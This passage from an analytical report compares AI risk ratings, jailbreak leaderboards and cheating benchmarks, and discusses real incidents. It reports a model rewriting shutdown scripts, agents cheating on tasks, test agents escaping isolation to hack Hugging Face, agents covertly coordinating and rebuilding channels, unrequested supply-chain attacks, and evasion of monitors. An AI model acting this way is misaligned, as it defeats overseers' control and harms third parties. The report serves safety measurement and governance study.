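
risk = capability × (1 − safety)

When capability and refusal are both scored from 0 to 1, a very capable model with strong refusals (0.9 for capability and 0.95 for refusal) has a risk of 0.045. A moderately capable model with weak refusals (0.5 and 0.4) has a risk of 0.30, almost seven times as high.

This helps explain why Concordia's ratings seem to conflict with developers' decisions. Concordia rated the GPT and Claude families as stably low in risk across all four domains. Yet in 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). METR's examples of these precautionary decisions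 include Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The developers were judging capability, while Concordia was estimating something closer to residual risk, so the safeguards a developer adds after such a decision would lower the model's risk index.

Both ratings can be right, but they are useful for different threats. *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three dangers that companies' safety frameworks address: misuse through the company's own service, misalignment, and theft of the model's weights. A low risk index is reassuring about misuse through the service but much less so about theft, since a thief could bypass the safeguards. The capability score is the better guide to theft, although it may be too low for Claude and GPT models if they refused some of the capability questions.

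Concordia has one way to compare models without choosing how to weight capability against safety. It identifies the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score, a set economists would call a Pareto frontier. For any index that rises with capability and falls with safety, the riskiest model will be on this frontier, so someone deciding which models deserve attention can start there before settling on weights.

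The choice of test still affects the result. Concordia used two sets of harmful biological requests to measure refusals. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the requests, but on SOSBench's biology questions only 15% did. Strong biological safeguards therefore look more than twice as common on the first test as on the second.

Comparisons over time need the same caution. In the first report, the highest risk index recorded so far had risen over the past year by 17% for chemical risk, 31% for cyber, 38% for biological risk and 50% for loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026, and the August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Because this increase came with a new version of the platform, a change of method may explain part of it.

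### Is honesty a measure of control?

For loss of control, Concordia's first report relied partly on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or hide what it is doing. Measuring honesty for this reason is sensible, since people who supervise a model rely partly on what it reports.

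But a model can lie under pressure while still under its operator's control. If a company instructs a model to hide a product's defects and the model lies to customers, it is obeying its operator. A model that refused would be more honest but less obedient. The reverse case is more worrying, because a model trying to escape supervision would have a reason to answer honestly on a test and lie only when lying helped it escape. A low MASK score is therefore a reason to doubt a model's trustworthiness, but a high score is weak evidence that people could shut the model down.

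Concordia AI's more recent work measures behaviour more closely related to loss of control. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. However, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without external guardrails, and in 12% with them. A single loss-of-control grade would have to combine a reassuring capability result with an alarming behavioural one. Concordia urges caution about the shutdown result because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

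The same assessment shows how capability and residual risk can differ. DeepSeek's model was less capable than the strongest models in all five areas tested, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. A ranking by capability alone would therefore make it look relatively safe despite this weakness. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points, but people who download the weights can leave them off. DeepSeek is also second from last in the Systemic Risk Index, which is consistent with Concordia's findings of weak protection, although the two projects may have tested different versions of the model.

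DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. The fee didn't depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise the findings, some of which are unflattering. Concordia also has a working relationship with Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the models it compared with DeepSeek's. A joint team from Concordia and Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Readers should know about such ties when they use the ratings, though none of this is evidence of bias.

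### Zones with yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) attaches an action to each rating. In each risk area, a yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks a risk that the laboratory considers intolerable. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its development or deployment should stop.

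To place a model in a zone, the laboratory considers where someone would deploy it, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities the harm would require. The 2025 edition covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model had crossed a red line, but for biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

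A coloured zone is easier to act on than a C+ because it comes with a recommendation, but it doesn't rank the models within it. The 2025 edition reported that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually declining in newly released models. Such a decline could continue for several generations without moving any model out of its zone.

The laboratory's updated assessment in 2026 covered five areas: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. It no longer treated biological and chemical risks or collusion as separate areas. Someone comparing the two lists might think the laboratory had stopped worrying about biological weapons, when it may only have chosen to study other subjects in more depth that year.

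The contents of the remaining areas changed too. The laboratory added 17 complex scenarios to its cyber-offence test. In the area of uncontrolled AI research, it now concentrated on agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. This is somewhat related to self-improvement, but it differs greatly from testing whether a model can do the work of a research team.

### Scope, measurement and weight

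Financial analysts have a similar problem with ratings of how sustainable companies are. Different agencies often rate the same company very differently. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sorted 709 indicators from six agencies into 64 common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: the agencies include different subjects. One counts lobbying and another doesn't.
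- Measurement: they use different indicators for the same subject. One judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases.
- Weight: they disagree about how much each subject matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. An equivalent calculation for AI would require the three projects to rate the same models at about the same time. Comparing the projects on measurement, scope and weight is still useful.

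| Project | Scope | Measurement of loss of control | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Risk Index | The EU Code's four risks | Stated wishes for power, resources and survival | Equal for each risk, with an optional weight for capability |
| Concordia AI's first monitoring report | Cyber, biological, chemical, loss of control | Honesty under pressure, among other tests | Capability and safety combined in each domain |
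| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Seven areas, including collusion | Scheming, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, as separate areas | A separate zone for each area |

Because ratings differ in scope, a developer with good persuasion safeguards would get credit for them in the Systemic Risk Index but not in Concordia's first report, which had no manipulation domain. The difference is even larger between ratings of models and ratings of companies. The Systemic Risk Index rates models, while the Future of Life Institute grades the same nine developers on company practice. The two rankings are broadly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.75, but xAI is third in the Systemic Risk Index and seventh in the institute's ranking.

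How the institute collects evidence may contribute to that gap. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators, largely from public documents and a survey that xAI didn't answer. A company whose models refuse harmful requests can still publish little about how it manages risk. Averaging xAI's two ranks would put it fifth, which describes neither its models nor its practices.

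Differences in how it is measured are probably the largest source of disagreement about loss of control. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, uses another measure under this heading, the rate at which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. A column headed "loss of control" could contain that figure, a MASK score, a rate of rewriting shutdown scripts or a set of stated preferences, and there is little reason to expect a model to rank the same on each.

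Weighting seems to matter less, at least within the Systemic Risk Index. Giving equal weight to each test instead of each category made only one pair of developers swap places. The capability slider is a much bigger change, but it is partly a change of scope because it adds a new subject.

Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy. When projects weight categories differently, readers can reweight the category scores themselves if those scores are published. When projects cover different subjects, readers can limit the comparison to the subjects they share. Disagreements are harder to resolve when projects measure the same subject with different tests, because someone has to find out which test better predicts the harm.

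Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote the framework that the laboratory's zones are based on, so agreement between their ratings would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams.

### The case for composite scores

Combining tests by averaging them removes some of the noise in individual results. If one test has a standard error of 7 points, the mean of four independent tests with the same error has a standard error of 3.5. A composite score also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only its best result. Google could truthfully quote its 97.2 on HarmBench, but the CBRN score also includes its 24.6 on SOSBench.

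Averaging works best when the tests measure roughly the same thing. In the Systemic Risk Index, Anthropic scores highest in all four categories and Mistral scores lowest. One likely reason is that many of the tests measure willingness to refuse, whatever the subject. This overlap makes the overall score a more reliable measure of refusal, but the four category scores contain less separate information about four different risks than a reader would expect from the headings.

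A published composite with debatable weights can also be easier to correct than an expert judgement whose reasons are private. Emmerson and colleagues released their data, code and mappings, so critics can change the weights or drop a test they consider irrelevant and see how the scores change. Critics can rarely do this with developers' threshold decisions.

The strongest argument for a composite score would be that it predicts failures. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests this with a score built from behaviours that might lead to loss of control. The researchers then ran 13 frontier models through contained scenarios in which models pursued misaligned goals and tried to evade monitoring. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84.

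This is encouraging because it links a composite to behaviour outside the tests that produced it. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The same team also designed the score and the scenarios, so both may rest on the same mistaken idea of how control would fail. A more demanding test would use another team's scenarios and check whether the composite predicts failures better than its best single component does.

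## Common tests and real incidents as outside checks

Much of the sorting error arises because developers run different tests under different conditions. An outside group can remove many of those differences by running the same test on every model. Real incidents provide another check because they show what AI systems did beyond the tasks people had set them.

### Four models, one set of attacks

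FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compares the safeguards of rival models. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not how they compare with a competitor's.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 1,500 jailbreak attacks on four models in July. A program had assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer had assembled the other 500. The study treated five domains separately: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 harmful requests, and an attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the team first tried every attack on 8 requests per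 domain. If an attack worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they used all 72.

| Model | Random attacks that passed | Expert attacks that passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

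The gap between hundreds and zero is far too large to be noise. The totals are less informative because they depend on the mix of attacks. With 1,000 expert attacks and 500 random ones, the same success rates would have given Grok a total of about 800 and Gemini about 470.

The other two models may still be breakable despite their zeros. If none of 1,000 random attacks passes, the true pass rate could be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, so a 0.3% pass rate would mean at least 300,000 working attacks. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. FAR.AI therefore describes its leaderboard as a floor and doesn't certify any model as secure.

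The models' reasoning settings also differed in the first stage, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on medium and Grok and Gemini on high. Timm and colleagues don't expect this to affect the comparison, because they lowered the setting only for models on which they found no universal jailbreaks. That is reassuring only if less reasoning makes a model easier to break. Even if it doesn't, the difference in settings is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

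### What the 75% cut-off hides

An attack must work on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests to count as universal, so one that works on 53 gets the same result as one that works on none. The cut-off also ignores severity. An attack can count as universal even if it fails on the 18 most dangerous requests, and an attack that works only on those 18 is not counted.

A high cut-off makes sense because the experts who reviewed the more technical requests partly disagreed about whether some of the chemical and explosives requests were workable or clearly harmful. With a cut-off of 75%, a few doubtful requests are unlikely to decide whether an attack passes.

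Grading errors matter more. A language model graded the answers, and people checked 600 of its grades. It had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If an attack truly works on a share t of the requests, the grader should on average record

recorded share = t × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − t) × 0.023

The true success rate, t, has to be about 0.98 for the recorded share to reach 75%. The grader missed 33% of the successes in biology, so even an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average and usually miss the 75% cut-off. In cyber, where the grader missed 11.4%, a true success rate of about 84% would be enough to reach it. The same written cut-off may therefore be much stricter in biology than in cyber.

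This calculation may exaggerate the problem. Most of the checked answers came from a sample that the team balanced between recorded successes and recorded failures, so the miss rate could be lower for the strongest attacks. Ten expert attacks also passed in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so passing was clearly possible.

No expert attacks passed in biology on Grok 4.5, down from ten on its predecessor. The same grader judged both versions, so the drop probably reflects better biological safeguards. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor. A single CBRN heading would have combined biology with the chemical, radiological and nuclear results and hidden the improvement.

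According to FAR.AI's announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. In the technical report, however, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that passes in at least one domain. Someone who copied the announcement's claim into a table could easily record a biological failure that the expert search didn't find.

### The order changes with the test

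Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and covers more subjects than FAR.AI's leaderboard. Gray Swan lists four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It lists security as one of five "general" risks. Someone who sorted only the catastrophic results into the EU Code's categories would therefore have no results for cyber offence.

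The newest models from OpenAI and Google rank in the same order on three of the benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra helped attackers with chemical weapons on 1.4% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol on 2.3% and Gemini 4 Neon on 5.7%. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, respectively. The models cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8%, 1.1% and 8.0% of runs.

According to iAfrica, a news site summarising the tracker's launch, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on a different benchmark, with Anthropic's models close behind. This benchmark tests resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for cheating, so a developer's rank depends on which test is used.

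The choice of model matters too. iAfrica quotes a cheating rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and prompt injection rates of 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for Carbon. Because these figures come from different models, they don't show that Google's models cheat a great deal but resist manipulation well. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. A fair comparison would use the same model for both tests.

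Even the tracker's percentages use different units. The misuse rates are the chance of success in one attempt, whereas the prompt-injection rates are the chance of success within 15 attacks, so Argon's 2.3% and Neon's 5.7% are clearly not on the same scale. If Neon's 5.7% for chemical misuse applied independently to each attempt, an attacker with 15 attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding. Repeated attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

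Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the items measure the risks named in the category headings.

A second common test gives some idea of how much the choice of scenarios affects results. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built CheatBench to measure how often models take dishonest shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. Both tests put Anthropic's model near the honest end and Grok near the other, which suggests that they measure a similar tendency. But the rates are much less consistent than the ordering, and a rule that rated any cheating rate above 10% as High would give Opus 5.5 that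 label only on CheatBench.

Gray Swan classifies cheating under loss of control. This is reasonable if a model that ignores the purpose of a small task may also ignore limits on a larger one. But Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem. If a model stops cheating when told to, its cheating is weaker evidence of lost control than if it continues.

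### Sharing a test isn't the same as sharing conditions

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exchange the first of its kind. The models are now old, but the practical difficulties of the exchange could arise in any common test.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. An AI agent based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another copy of Claude scored them. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. Both companies had relaxed some external filters for the exercise, so the results describe the models rather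 than the products people used.

Anthropic built its testing software for Claude, so OpenAI's models were working in an unfamiliar setting. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. The software also didn't save the models' private reasoning from one turn to the next. In a test of whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how capable the models were when running in this software. A table of success rates alone could make Claude look far more dangerous, partly because the software suited it better.

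Results for misuse also varied with the tool. When Anthropic used a second automated auditor, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models. Bowman and colleagues therefore didn't aim for precise numerical comparisons between the two companies. They regard some of their tests mainly as proof that a behaviour can occur.

A tester can deal with unequal set-ups in two ways, and both have drawbacks. Giving every model the same tools is simple, but may favour the models that those tools suit. Giving each model its best tools comes closer to what a determined user could achieve, but the results then also reflect differences in the tools. The UK AI Security Institute found that this choice can matter. On a software-engineering benchmark in late 2024, the best agent software raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with minimal software.

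Even a test with a perfectly equal set-up may not measure what it is meant to measure, a problem of construct validity. PropensityBench, a test by the data company Scale and academic partners, gives an agent a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, o4-mini's rate of using it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 12.2% to 47.1% (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025, *Crumbling Under Pressure*). The models had information that the tool had the same harmful consequences under either name.

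The low rates with the original names may therefore partly measure whether a model avoids alarming words. Two laboratories could use those names, get identical scores and still misjudge how the models would behave with tools whose names don't reveal the danger.

### Three measures called autonomy

PropensityBench has a separate domain for self-proliferation, alongside biology, chemistry and cyber. The UK AI Security Institute also tests replication separately, but under a broader heading called autonomy skills, which covers simplified AI research, simplified self-replication, and the precursor skills a model would need before it could do anything hazardous.

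The skills grouped under "autonomy" can improve at different speeds. Models completed fewer than 5% of the institute's hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025, when success on the replication tests had reached 60%. A combined "autonomy" score of 50% would match neither result, and a later rise to 60% could come from better programming, better replication or both.

A model that fails a simplified task will probably fail the full one, but passing doesn't show that it could handle the parts the testers removed. The institute had seen no spontaneous replication in models released up to October 2025, but the following year agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

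### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but the agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites OpenAI's preliminary account, in which the agents obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents were pursuing something their operators hadn't intended.

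The attack belongs under cyber because the agents exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained extra privileges and moved between systems. It also belongs under loss of control because they left the area where they were allowed to work. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous while obeying a malicious user, and can disobey without being dangerous. In this attack, the agents were skilled and also acted outside their instructions.

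A record filed only under cyber would suggest that someone had used the agents to attack a company. Refusing hacking requests from users, the obvious response, wouldn't have helped because no user had made one. A record filed only under loss of control would leave out how skilled the agents were and that another company was the victim. It could sit in the same column as a record of an agent that copied an answer key, without showing the difference in severity.

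The UK institute (AISI) found a similar combination in September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the permitted scope. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target depends on, such as a software package.

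Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's, but the ratio alone doesn't establish which kind of risk grew. A model completes such an attack only if it tries and then succeeds:

completion rate = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models tried in 40% of runs. Astra would then have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, so the whole difference would be skill. If instead both had succeeded in 75% of their attempts, Astra would have tried in about 39% of runs and Sol in about 8%, and the whole difference would be propensity. The 40% and 75% figures are invented for illustration. Filing the result only under cyber encourages readers to attribute the difference to skill, while filing it only under loss of control encourages them to attribute it to propensity. Recording attempt and success rates separately would show readers which explanation is closer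 to the truth.

The two events also differ in ways that neither category captures.

| Detail to record | Attack on Hugging Face | AISI's test of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised work | Tasks inside an isolated cyber evaluation | Cyber work within a permitted scope |
| What happened | Agents broke into another company | The model attacked targets outside the scope |
| Real victims | Yes | No |
| State of the safeguards | The isolation failed | The testers had OpenAI's classifiers switched off |
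| Frequency | One event with many agents | 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol |

A database can file such an event under both headings without double counting. FAR.AI, for example, counts a jailbreak that works in three domains under each domain but only once in the model's total. Timm and colleagues also publish how many domains the jailbreaks cover.

### How far incidents can correct the ratings

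The attack on Hugging Face was better evidence of hacking ability than a high score on the original test would have been. If agents obtain a test's answers, their score no longer measures the skill the test was built for, but breaking into a well-known company demonstrates that skill directly. An incident can therefore reveal a capability even when the evaluation result is worthless.

A single incident doesn't provide a rate. METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages around the attack and about 700 joined the attack itself. A database could record this as one incident or as 700 misbehaving agents. The agents also influenced one another, so they don't count as 700 independent tests. AISI's simulation gives a rate because testers repeated the same situation, but the situation was artificial.

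Common tests are also poorly suited to studying coordination between agents, because most examine one model at a time. Kasirzadeh (2024) warned in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that several models together might cause a catastrophe, and that assessments of a single model could miss this risk. Testing groups of agents would help but is harder. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system and then to many agents adds sources of variation to the result.

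Even a low cheating rate can produce several cases when there are many agents. Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If 1,200 agents each had that chance of cheating, we would expect about ten to cheat. Whether that matters depends on what those ten do, and the rate doesn't measure severity.

Incidents reach the public only if someone notices them and chooses to disclose them. CSIS reports that weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel. Without the outage, the earlier coordination might have gone unnoticed for longer.

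Comparing developers by their number of published incidents can penalise the careful ones. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One detects 16 and publishes them all, while the other detects four and publishes two. The first company would look eight times as dangerous. Incident counts are more useful alongside information about how much each company monitors and which incidents it has to report. Even then, a few incidents a year are not enough to rank developers reliably.

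Laboratory trials can check ratings of biological-weapons risk without waiting for an incident. AISI's uplift trial measured only whether people could write a feasible protocol. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. That trial used models from mid-2025 and could have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't establish that newer models are safe. But it is a reason not to treat a higher score for written protocols as an equal increase in the ability to make a weapon.
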